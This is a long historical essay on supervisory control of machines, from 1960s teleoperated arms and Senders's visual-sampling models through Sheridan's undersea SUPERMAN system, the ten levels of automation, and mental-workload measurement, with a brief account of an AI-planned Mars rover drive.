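Hill and Bliss wrote a 116-instruction program for removing a nut from a bolt. The operator first steered the arm to the container for the nut and saved that position. The operator then saved a test position an inch or two behind the nut, gripped the nut with the arm and started the program. The arm turned the nut half a turn and pulled it, with reduced force, toward the test position. If the nut was still on the bolt, the arm could not reach that position and went back for another half-turn. Once the arm reached the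 test position, it carried the nut to the container and let go, and the program rang a bell on the teletype.

*A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, their conference paper on the same system, reports a trial of this task with full turns instead of half-turns. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, which they rounded to three, the program cut completion time by a factor of more than five compared with manual control. It also saved time with no delay, though less.

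The result differs from McCandlish's largely because of the task. Turning a nut five or six times repeats the same few movements, and under manual control each one may require a wait. A single command replaced nearly all of these movements, whereas McCandlish's routines each took over one stage of a short job and the subject waited between stages. The SRI trial was also very small. One subject, with Hill's initials, did the task twice under each condition. The developers had designed the task around their own program, and had spent time writing the program before the trial. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation: A preliminary evaluation* reports another trial in which operators also finished sooner under supervisory control and preferred it to manual control. Together these results suggest that supervisory control saves time when one command can replace many waits, but that having a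 few routines does not guarantee this.

### From the laboratory to Mars

Ferrell and Sheridan had expected practical supervisory manipulators "in the not too distant future", but funding for the space work ran out first. In the 1960s NASA had paid for a major effort on teleoperators as part of its nuclear rocket project. Sheridan recalled that after the project was cancelled, space teleoperation and telerobots received little support throughout the 1970s. Factories meanwhile took up simpler robots, mostly for spot welding and paint spraying, and Sheridan's laboratory turned to undersea work with a system called SUPERMAN. In his review from the 1980s, Sheridan still called the understanding of how people and computers cooperate "very primitive" and thought it hardly justified the word "telerobot".

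Supervisory control eventually became unavoidable for driving rovers on Mars because radio signals take so long to get there. In December 2025 a signal took about twenty minutes to reach the planet, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. With that delay, an operator who drove a rover one metre at a time and waited for a picture after each move would need almost a week to cover 246 metres. NASA's Perseverance rover covered that distance in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025.

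*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, explains how this works. For 28 years human planners have studied images and data from Mars and sketched each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan to the rover, which picks its own path from one waypoint to the next. The waypoints are the subgoals that Ferrell and Sheridan wanted the operator to supply.

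For a 210-metre drive on 8 December and the drive on 10 December, Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied them instead. It analysed orbital images and slope measurements, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced the route. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This check is the home loop of the 1967 diagram on a much larger scale. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how the human planners could afterwards use an animation of the drive to see why the rover had chosen one path over another.

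## How often a supervisor should look: monitoring models, 1964 to 1980

A person who steers a machine by hand has to watch it almost all the time. Once a computer closes the control loop, the person can look away. McCandlish's subjects had already managed with brief glimpses of their task. One person can then supervise many processes, but has to decide which instrument to look at next and how long to leave the others alone. Between 1964 and 1980 researchers tried to calculate the best way to do this and to measure how close people came to it.

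### Two looks for every swing

In 1964 the psychologist John Senders used Shannon's mathematics of communication to work out how often an observer has to look at an instrument. He treated the movement of the instrument's needle as a mixture of slow and fast swings. The frequency of the fastest swing, in cycles a second, is the signal's bandwidth, W. Shannon had shown that readings taken 1/(2W) seconds apart are enough to reconstruct the whole movement, so the observer has to look 2W times a second.

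A needle that swings up and down once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz. An observer who looks once every ten seconds always sees it in the same place and may think it has stopped. An observer who looks slightly more often than every five seconds sees it at different points in its swing, and no other swing of that speed or slower would fit all the readings.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report to NASA, set out this derivation along with a formula for the length of each look:

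D = K × log₂(A/E) + C

Here D is the length of the look, A is how far the needle typically strays from its average, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C is the time needed to move the eyes. A finer reading therefore takes longer. With K at 0.2 seconds, which they considered reasonable, and C at 0.1 seconds, a look takes 0.3 seconds if A is twice E and 0.7 seconds if A is eight times E. Multiplying D by 2W gives the share of the observer's time that the instrument takes.

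For rough estimates, Senders assumed that each look took 0.4 seconds, the average in the studies he knew of people reading aircraft-type instruments. Suppose a panel has three dials with bandwidths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 hertz. The operator must look at them 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 times a second, or 1.6 times in all, which takes up 64 per cent of the operator's time. Another 0.5-hertz dial would bring the total to 2.6 looks a second and 104 per cent, so the operator could not keep up. A designer could do this calculation before building the panel, which was what NASA wanted from the research.

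The theory also offered a new explanation of where pilots look. Fitts and his colleagues had studied 40 pilots making instrument landings and concluded that the pilots looked most often at the most important instruments. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that they may have done so because those instruments had the fastest-moving needles. Fitts had not recorded the needles' movements, so nobody could test this suggestion.

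### What the students' eyes did

Senders first tested the theory on five students, who watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz for an hour a day for thirty days. They pressed a switch whenever a needle crossed a limit, while a film camera recorded their eyes. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the rate of looking rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a correlation of 0.98. The rate increased by 2.44 looks per second for each extra hertz, while the theory predicted 2.

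The fit was partly due to the design of the test. Shannon's theorem applies to an observer who wants to know the needle's position at every moment, but the students only had to notice when it passed the limit. Senders and colleagues later explained that how often the students looked had followed bandwidth because all the needles ranged equally widely and had the same limit. An observer needs to look only occasionally at a fast needle that never comes near its limit.

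They next tried six dials with a total bandwidth of 1.20 hertz, almost a full load if each look took 0.4 seconds. Five high-school students practised for ten hours. The experimenters promised them bonuses for accuracy but handed out the money at random. Equipment faults affected two students' films, so the main results come from about 4,000 looks by the other three.

| Bandwidth of dial (hertz) | Looks a second in theory | Looks a second by the students |
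|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students checked the three fastest dials at rates fairly close to the theory's predictions, but they checked the slowest far more often than necessary. They needed to look at the 0.03-hertz dial only every 17 seconds and looked every four or five.

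The good match on the fast dials depends on a correction. When a person looks at the same dial twice in a row, the film shows one long look. Senders and colleagues assumed that the eyes moved between dials at random, and that each dial's chance of a look was proportional to how often it needed one. On that assumption, 40 per cent of the looks at the fastest dial would be repeats that the film could not show, so they raised the rate from the 0.49 looks a second on the film to 0.82. But they took the 40 per cent from the theory they were testing.

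They had two main explanations for the extra looks at slow dials. The first was that observers forget. An observer grows less sure of a reading as the memory of it fades, as well as because the needle may have moved, so even a slow dial needs a look every few seconds. The second was that their needles, driven by sums of regular waves, were too predictable and left the students with time to spare. When they repeated the test with needles driven by electronic noise, films of two students showed looking rates closer to the theory. These students looked away from the dials only about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent in the other experiments.

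### When the next look depends on the last

An observer who has just seen a needle close to its limit has good reason to look again soon. Senders and colleagues therefore also worked out a rule in which the observer waits until the chance of finding the needle past its limit reaches a chosen level. The wait ends when:

L = ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²)

Y is the last reading and L is the limit, both measured from the needle's average position. The standard deviation, σ, is the needle's typical distance from that average. The correlation between the needle's position at the last look and its position now is ρ, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. The value of n sets the risk that the observer accepts, with 2.33 corresponding to a risk of 1 per cent.

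Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the correlation between readings decays exponentially, falling to 37 per cent after ten seconds. An observer who sees the needle at its average can wait 6.7 seconds before looking again, but one who sees it halfway to the limit can wait only 1.3 seconds.

Testing this rule required recording the needles and the eyes at the same time, which the equipment of the 1960s could not do. Eisma and colleagues did so half a century later, when they repeated the six-dial test with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its needle was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, so they could hardly have learned the six bandwidths. They probably noticed movement out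 of the corner of the eye.

The average rate of looking still rose in a straight line with bandwidth and closely matched Senders's six-dial results. It rose by about 0.6 looks a second for each hertz, counting only the looks that an eye tracker can distinguish. With the same allowance for repeat looks that the tracker cannot detect, the theory predicts about 1.2, so the students responded to bandwidth about half as strongly as predicted. The slope was 1.0 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the panel and 0.44 when they were mostly in the corners, which is a good reason to put fast instruments in the centre.

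Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, conclude that Senders's insights and findings "withstand the test of time". That is fair for the link between bandwidth and how often an observer looks, but the replication counts against the simplest of the models, in which the observer returns to each dial at a fixed rate.

### What a look is worth

A supervisor reads an instrument to act on it, and each look takes time from other work. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gave a procedure for choosing the interval between looks that brings the best overall payoff. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available.

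The procedure relies on preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for estimating the value of information before getting it. Suppose a pump has two settings, and the right one earns ten points and the wrong one none. Immediately after reading the gauge, the supervisor knows which setting is right, so a second look is worth nothing. Some time later, the setting has only an 80 per cent chance of still being right. Leaving it alone would earn eight points on average and looking first would earn ten, so a look is now worth two points, before subtracting any penalty for looking.

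A simple case shows how to find the best interval. Suppose each look costs c, and the loss from out-of-date controls grows by g for every second since the last look. If the supervisor looks every T seconds, the average cost per second is:

c/T + gT/2

Suppose each look costs c, and the cost per second of not looking starts at zero after each look and grows at a rate g. With T seconds between looks, the average cost per second is c/T + gT/2, which is smallest when T = √(2c/g). If c is 8 and g is 1, the best interval is four seconds and the cost is 4 a second. Looking every two seconds or every eight costs 5 a second, so halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only a quarter.

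In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) compared people with an optimum of this kind. Their subjects had to predict a randomly wandering signal and chose when to look. The score combined a penalty for looking with the square of the prediction error. The subjects fell short in several consistent ways. In particular, they avoided long intervals between looks even when waiting would have improved their scores, much as the high-school students had kept returning to the slow dials. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the task for which each subject's behaviour would have been nearly ideal, and measured the error by how far that task differed from the real one. For example, a subject might have acted as though the signal changed faster than it did.

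### Several jobs at once

Some of the things a supervisor notices also take time to deal with. Tulga and Sheridan (1980) studied this problem in *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*. Their subjects watched a computer screen on which blocks appeared and moved towards a deadline. Each block stood for a job. Its width showed the time the job needed, and its height showed the value of each second's work on it. A subject could work on only one block at a time and lost any part of a block that was unfinished when it reached the deadline.

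Tulga and Sheridan compared the subjects with a mathematical model that calculated the order of work with the highest total value. The most valuable job is not always the best one to start with. Suppose two jobs each take four seconds. The first is worth 10 points a second and is due in ten seconds, and the second is worth 6 points a second and is due in four. Starting with the first job earns 40 points and leaves no time for the second, while starting with the second leaves time for both and earns 64.

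The subjects' choices were broadly similar to the model's. When jobs arrived faster than subjects could do them, planning ahead helped little because a valuable job was always waiting, and they tended to take whichever was worth most at that moment. The mental load they reported rose as jobs came faster but fell once they could no longer keep up, apparently because they had given up planning. If operators in a real control room react the same way, their reported load could fall just as they begin to miss things, which would be a problem for the workload scales that other researchers were developing.

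### Waiting for something rare

Senders and colleagues intended their theory for an observer at peak load. They thought the underloaded case harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. But a supervisor of reliable automation is underloaded most of the time.

An equipment fault stopped the fastest needle while one of the students was being filmed. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 times in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking. She spread the time this saved fairly evenly over the other five dials. The theory supports her decision to ignore the needle, since a signal with no bandwidth does not need to be looked at. In a power station, however, a needle may stop because its sensor has failed, and an operator who has learned to skip it may not notice when it starts to move again.

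The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had studied a similar problem during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in one-second steps. It made a double step twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to report each one. Watchers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

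Mackworth's observers missed many events even though they had only one thing to watch. Senders and colleagues reasoned that such a person, if not distracted, would detect nearly every event.

The clock test was unusually hard in that a double step lasted only a moment, whereas a warning light in a control room can stay on until someone deals with it. Mackworth prevented most of the decline by alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests, or by telling the watchers whether they had caught each signal. Senders and colleagues mention another remedy from later research, presenting the same signal in more than one way, for example by sound as well as sight.

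In other respects monitoring was easier in the laboratory than in a real plant, because signals came more often. Serious failures in a plant may be years apart, whereas Mackworth's double steps came 24 times an hour. In the videos that Eisma and colleagues used, needles crossed their limits about once a second in total. Even so, the students caught only 31 per cent of the crossings on the slowest dial, against at least 46 per cent on each of the others.

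The models also require someone to specify how the signals behave and how much a mistake matters. Senders's dials mostly moved independently, but the readings of an aircraft's instruments are related, and a pilot who knows the relationships can use one reading to decide where to look next. Senders and colleagues made two of the six needles move almost together, with a correlation of 0.9. Only one of the five students noticed, and the group gave the pair nearly as much attention as two unrelated dials would have needed. The researchers suspected that this result would not hold for pilots. After the 1983 workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy reported that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate.

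The costs are especially hard to know when failures are rare. Suppose each failure costs a fixed amount for every second that nobody notices it. The square-root formula still gives the best interval between checks, and a failure that is a hundred times rarer justifies waiting ten times as long. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that failures are a hundred times rarer than they are will check a tenth as often as the optimum, and the total cost will be about five times the minimum. Researchers who later defined complacency as checking less often than the optimum, rather than as missing a failure, therefore had to know how reliable the automation was.

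## Undersea robots and the ten levels of automation, 1975 to 1980

When NASA stopped paying for research on remote manipulation, Sheridan's laboratory found new sponsors for undersea work. In the 1970s the US Office of Naval Research and Sea Grant, a federal programme for marine research, supported its research on mechanical arms on the seabed that a person could operate from a ship.

The Navy had seen the value of such machines in 1966, when it had to recover an American hydrogen bomb from the sea off Palomares, Spain. Brooks and Sheridan (1979) recount in *Superman* that the bomb lay on a steep slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, still attached to a parachute that drifted in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker to the bomb, and its crew kept their distance after that. CURV, a vehicle controlled from the surface, made the attachments and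 raised the bomb. Within ten years the number of remotely controlled undersea vehicles in use grew from a handful to more than 50.

The oil industry had a larger and more routine need. In the Navy report *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible*, Bosse and Heckman (1980) note that 16 per cent of the world's crude oil came from offshore wells in 1977. US waters contained about 7,000 miles of pipeline, and the Gulf of Mexico had more than 3,000 structures that needed regular inspection and repair.

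Divers did most of this work, at great risk. The MIT/Marine Industry Collegium's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976), a brief for companies, cites a British report that put deaths among North Sea divers at 10 per 1,000 a year, 33 times the rate in coal mining. Divers were also expensive. On a two-day job, a four-person team cost about $2,400 per hour of work at 200 feet and $3,763 at 500 feet. A remotely controlled vehicle cost at most $600 an hour, but divers worked about four times as fast as people using manipulators, so the same work cost about $2,400 by vehicle. That equaled the divers' cost at 200 feet and was more than a third lower at 500. On a five-day job, the divers' hourly cost was lower, and they remained cheaper than the vehicle to somewhat beyond 500 feet.

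These comparisons were rough. The fourfold ratio was an average from tests in a shallow tank, where divers were only slightly faster at tapping holes but thirty times as fast at joining close-fitting connectors. Depth also slows a diver more than it slows a machine. Still, the comparisons show why better control of the arm was worth money, since every gain in its speed made the break-even depth shallower.

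### Modest help instead of autonomous robots

Operators of many undersea arms worked a separate switch for each joint and had to judge which combination of joint movements would take the hand where they wanted it. Few undersea arms had force feedback like that of Goertz's arms, probably because the master arms were too bulky for a submersible's cabin.

Sheridan saw little prospect of replacing these operators with autonomous robots. Many undersea jobs, like those in space, were different each time, and nobody had a robot that could do them alone or knew how to build one. Failures at sea were also expensive, so designs had to be cautious. He thought the quickest and most reliable course was to add a modest amount of computing to existing teleoperators and leave perception, planning and decisions to a person. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough for this. He expected them to take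 over more of the operator's functions in time, but thought this would make the remaining ones more demanding.

He distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to work together. They share control when both work on a task at the same time, for example when the person moves the hand along a pipe and the computer keeps it at a constant distance. They trade control when one passes the task to the other, as McCandlish's subjects did when they switched on the grasping routine.

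Computer help would be especially useful if the vehicle had no cable. A long cable is heavy and creates drag, but a vehicle without one has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,600 metres a second. At a depth of 1,600 metres, an operator would wait two seconds to see the effect of a command, a delay like those Ferrell had studied for the Moon. An acoustic link also carried only about 30,000 bits a second, compared with 3 million for an optical fibre. At that rate, Brooks and Sheridan estimated, even a coarse picture would take another two seconds to arrive.

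### Teaching SUPERMAN to remove a nut

Thurston Brooks, one of Sheridan's master's students, built a system for supervisory manipulation called SUPERMAN. It linked a computer to an Argonne E-2, the type of arm Black had used. Operators taught the computer a task mostly by moving the arm and pressing buttons, whereas earlier command languages had relied mainly on typing.

Brooks distinguished "absolute" from "relative" tasks by looking at how people use their own arms. Taking a pen out of your own shirt pocket is absolute, because it requires the same joint movements wherever you stand. Taking a pen out of a friend's pocket is relative, because the movements depend on where the friend is. A tool rack bolted to an undersea vehicle is always in the same place, so a computer can fetch a tool by repeating recorded joint angles. A nut on a wellhead could be anywhere, so the computer has to adapt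 what it has learned to the nut's position.

To teach the computer to remove a nut, the operator did the following:

1. The operator pressed a button marking the task as relative.
2. The operator placed the hand on a nut, pressed a button to record the position, and set the strength of the grip.
3. The operator turned the hand half a turn and recorded the new position.
4. The operator entered a command to pull the hand back slightly along the bolt.
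5. The operator entered a test. If the arm met more than a chosen force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the computer was to let go, return the hand to its starting position and repeat the cycle. Otherwise the program ended.

The finished program had 14 lines, while the SRI program for a similar job had 116 instructions. The operator then taught a second, absolute program that dropped whatever the hand held into a box, joined the two programs and assigned them to one button. From then on the operator only had to place the hand on a nut and press the button. The arm removed the nut, put it in the box, went back to where it had started and returned control to the operator.

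The computer adapted the recorded positions with the equation:

H′ₖ = H′₀ × H₀⁻¹ × Hₖ

Each H is a four-by-four grid of numbers that gives the hand's position and orientation relative to the base of the arm. H₀ is the first position recorded during teaching and Hₖ is any later one. The product H₀⁻¹ × Hₖ describes the later position as seen from the first, such as "ten centimetres straight ahead". H′₀ is where the operator has placed the hand this time, and H′ₖ is where the hand must now go. If the hand faced north during teaching and faces east now, it moves ten centimetres east. Because the operator placed the hand at the start, the computer did not have to find the nut in a television picture, which Brooks thought computers would be unable to do reliably for many years.

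The operator could take back control at any time by pulling on the manual control. With a master-slave arm, the slave had moved while the master stayed still, so connecting them directly would have made the slave jump. The computer therefore kept the difference between their positions at first, then removed it at a steady rate, which the operator could increase. The computer also monitored the force on every joint. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded an alarm and waited for instructions.

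### Six tasks and four kinds of manual control

Brooks compared supervisory control with four manual modes. Two were master-slave control, with and without force feedback. In the other two, the operator set the speed of the hand's movements with a joystick or with switches. The operators watched on television, with one camera view or two and no transmission delay.

Of the seven subjects, two had only three hours' practice, four had about twenty, and Brooks had more than 200. They repeated each task five times under each set of conditions, for a total of 680 runs. Task time under supervisory control was the time the operator took to place the hand plus the time the computer took to finish. The table shows which manual modes were at least as quick as supervisory control.

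| Task | The operator's part under supervisory control | Manual modes at least as quick |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Press a button | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Press a button | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Place the hand on the nut | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Grip each block and press a button for its bucket | Both master-slave modes |
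| Open or close a valve | Place the hand on the valve | None with one view, the simpler modes with two |
| Dig plastic beads, standing in for soil, into a bucket | Position the shovel | Both master-slave modes |

In a later paper, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control had improved on every manual mode except master-slave control with force feedback, which was slightly faster but led to more errors. That is true overall, but in sorting and digging, which need little precision, a person who could simply reach out with a master arm was faster than the computer even without force feedback.

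Supervisory control had its greatest advantage over joysticks and switches, especially in fetching and returning tools. This comparison mattered most to the industry because switches were common on undersea arms and force feedback was rare. The untrained subjects also gained more from the computer than the trained ones.

Under supervisory control, subjects generally made fewer errors such as collisions, dropped objects and badly seated tools. In the sorting task, however, they sometimes pressed the wrong button and the computer put the block in the wrong bucket, an error that manual control did not allow.

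This was a larger test than McCandlish's or the one at SRI, but it had some of the same weaknesses. The averages for the tool and nut tasks each came from two practised subjects, and Brooks, who had built the system, was the only subject for the valve and digging tasks. He did not test for statistical significance. He also calculated the supervisory times for the nut and valve tasks instead of measuring them, adding the computer's fixed time to the time subjects had taken to reach the nut or valve by hand. These figures would not include any hesitation when control passed between the operator and the computer.

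The figures also leave out the time spent teaching the computer. If teaching a task takes ten minutes and the program saves 30 seconds per use, the operator must use it 20 times to break even. Sheridan and Verplank had proposed that supervisory control would outperform manual control once a task became complex enough, even counting the programming time. Brooks's results neither confirmed nor refuted this, partly because nobody had an independent measure of how complex each task was.

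The subjects complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests. The experimenters noticed only afterwards that they had run the supervisory trials back to back without complaints, so this suggests, but does not establish, that supervision is less tiring.

Brooks had hoped to add a time delay and a restricted picture, which he expected to favour supervisory control further, but he ran out of time. *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research* (Doelling, 1981) describes later experiments. In one, operators worked with only 10,000 or 20,000 bits of video a second, against about 47 million for ordinary television. At 20,000 bits a second, a picture of 128 by 128 dots in eight shades of grey can change only once every two and a half seconds. The operators could choose between sharper pictures and more frequent ones. They still managed to put pegs in holes and remove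 nuts. In another, a computer made the arm follow a moving target so that the operator could work as if the target were still. This saved a good deal of time on most tasks, but not on turning a valve.

MIT and the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego also built nearly identical pairs of computers so they could exchange software. The Navy intended to use its pair on EAVE WEST, a cable-free vehicle weighing about 400 pounds, with one computer on the surface and the other on board. Bosse and Heckman predicted, based on the MIT experiments, that this arrangement would work even better with a poor communication link.

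### The ten levels

Engineers choosing how much help to give an operator had no common way to describe the options between manual control and an autonomous robot. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) listed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people controlled undersea vehicles with different degrees of automation. The list has become one of the best-known parts of the research on supervisory control. It appears below in the shortened form that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000.

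| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto its choice, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
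| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The levels describe how a person and a computer handle a single decision. For example, a computer monitoring a seabed pipeline might detect a drop in pressure that may mean a leak.

- At level 3, the computer shows the operator the two most suitable responses, closing the upstream valve or slowing the pump. The operator chooses one and carries it out.
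- At level 5, it recommends closing the valve and does so when the operator presses "approve".
- At level 6, it announces that it will close the valve in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels.
- At level 10, it closes the valve without asking, and the operator may learn of this only when the flow stops.

When the operator does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Suppose a pipeline has 100 real leaks and 100 false alarms, and the operator misses one in ten of each but otherwise judges correctly. At level 5, ten real leaks continue and no false alarm stops the pipeline. At level 6, the computer stops every leak but also shuts the pipeline unnecessarily ten times. The better choice depends on whether a leak or a needless shutdown does more harm.

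One machine can operate at several levels of automation at once. With SUPERMAN, the operator alone decided which nut to remove, which is level 1. Once the program was running, the computer determined, without input from the operator, whether the nut had come off.

### The dispute over the scale

The scale combines who chooses and authorises the action, which separates levels 1 to 6, with what the computer reports afterwards, which is the only difference between levels 7 to 9. The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, because moving from 6 to 7 removes the operator's veto, while moving from 7 to 8 removes a message. The scale also has no place for a computer that leaves every decision to the operator but hides the readings needed to make them.

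A more basic objection is that the scale divides a fixed amount of control between people and computers, so each step towards automation takes some from the person. For this reason Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls the list "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He puts human control and automation on separate axes, so that a design can have a lot of both. Surgical robots, for example, use a great deal of automation to let surgeons make more precise cuts than they could by hand. Airbags have high automation and little human control because they must act in an instant. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, since the point is for the player to do it.

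Shneiderman's objection is strongest against rating a whole machine with one number. For a single decision, automation does reduce human control, as when the computer can operate the valve without the operator's approval. Surgery involves many decisions, so a surgeon keeps control of a highly automated robot by deciding where to cut while the robot handles the fine movement.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, object to dividing the work this way. They argue that designers should ask how a person and a machine depend on each other, and what each must be able to see, predict and direct in the other. In 2013 Bradshaw, Johnson and others listed the single scale of autonomy among the "deadly myths" of the field. Shneiderman agrees with them about the scale but rejects treating the computer as a teammate, which he thinks blurs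 human responsibility. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

Sheridan had already made an important change. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

- acquiring information
- analysing it
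- choosing an action
- carrying it out

In the pipeline example, sensors could collect the pressure readings and a computer could estimate the chance of a leak, both fully automatically. An operator could then decide what to do, and a motor could turn the valve. In another design, the operator could read a gauge, decide what to do and press the button for the motor. Both designs could be level 1 on the original list, although the operator's work is very different in each.

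Shneiderman thinks the four stages still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, because the stages let a designer automate everything except the decision. His objection better fits the many people who treated the original ten levels as steps toward full automation. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

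Researchers also used the middle of the scale in experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared levels of automation in a simulated control task, because intermediate levels might keep operators involved and better able to take over.

### Road vehicles and software agents

The best-known scale of this kind today is the one for cars, which SAE International, an engineering society, published in 2014. Its six levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 1 the car helps with one function, such as steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches. At level 3 it takes over the safety-critical functions under certain conditions, and at level 4 it drives itself within certain areas and weather conditions.

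Carmakers and regulators still use the SAE levels. These serve a different purpose from Sheridan and Verplank's levels, since they show who is driving and under what conditions, but not whether the car suggests, asks or informs. A level 2 driver is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, and the driver's attention is still the main protection against the car's mistakes. Shneiderman criticises the SAE scale for repeating the trade-off between automation and human control. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, warned against adding automation "because we can" without enough thought for the person.

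Similar scales now exist for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver's position is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and an observer's is close to level 7 or above. These names show what the user still has to do, but a single label can mislead because the role may change between decisions. If an agent reads files freely, asks before deleting them and sends a daily summary, its user is an observer when it reads files and an approver when it deletes them.

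## Measuring mental workload, 1969 to 1988

An operator at a higher level of automation may press a single button in an hour, and in the 1970s engineers had no agreed way to measure how hard such a person was working. The study of workload had begun in factories around 1930, when researchers timed workers' movements to set piece-work standards. For heavy labour, they could measure a worker's heart rate or oxygen use. But a supervisor mostly looks, remembers and decides, and can be overloaded with little physical effort.

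Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task demands. Sheridan and Simpson's *Toward the Definition and Measurement of the Mental Workload of Transport Pilots* (1979) gives practical reasons for measuring it. Airlines and regulators had to decide how many crew members a safe flight needs, what pilots and ground controllers should each do, and how long either should work before resting. Sheridan and Simpson worried most about sudden changes in workload, because a pilot bored from watching the autopilot may suddenly have to struggle to regain control of an unstable aircraft.

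### Why performance was not enough

Sheridan and Simpson thought that measuring how well people did a job gave warning of overload too late. People make up for a harder task by trying harder, so their performance stays level until they have no more effort to give, and then it drops. Suppose a pilot in a simulator keeps within 20 feet of the right path while handling one radio call a minute, then two, then three, but strays by 200 feet at four. At three calls the pilot had almost no effort in reserve, yet was still within 20 feet of the path.

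They expressed the reserve as a ratio:

ρ = M/C

The load ρ is M/C, where M is the person's average mental effort over a chosen period and C is the most effort the person can sustain. If tasks arrive at random, several sometimes arrive together, so they pile up well before ρ reaches 1. Sheridan and Simpson drew only a rough curve of this effect. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the average number in hand is ρ/(1 − ρ). This gives one task at half of capacity, four at 80 per cent and nineteen at 95 per cent. An operator at 80 per cent load has time to spare over an hour but still often has several tasks waiting.

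### One capacity or several

Sheridan and Simpson gave each part of the person, such as vision, hearing or the left hand, a ratio of its own. A pilot's eyes could be fully occupied while the ears were nearly idle. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a similar idea into multiple resource theory, which Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, summarise. According to Wickens, people use different mental resources for:

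- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and making a response
- spatial tasks, as against verbal ones
- seeing, as against hearing
- recognising objects, as against sensing movement and orientation at the edge of vision

Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because driving already takes up the eyes.

One experiment gave Wickens's theory mixed support. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, a 1988 chapter from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, describes an experiment in which people steered a marker on a screen while solving spatial puzzles. They did better at both tasks, and reported less workload, when they answered aloud than when they answered by hand, as the theory would predict. But the puzzles disturbed the steering less when people saw them than when they heard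 them, even though steering already needed the eyes. Spatial puzzles may be easier to understand by sight.

### Second tasks, bodily signals and ratings

Researchers measured workload mainly by giving operators a second task, recording signals from their bodies, or asking them for a rating.

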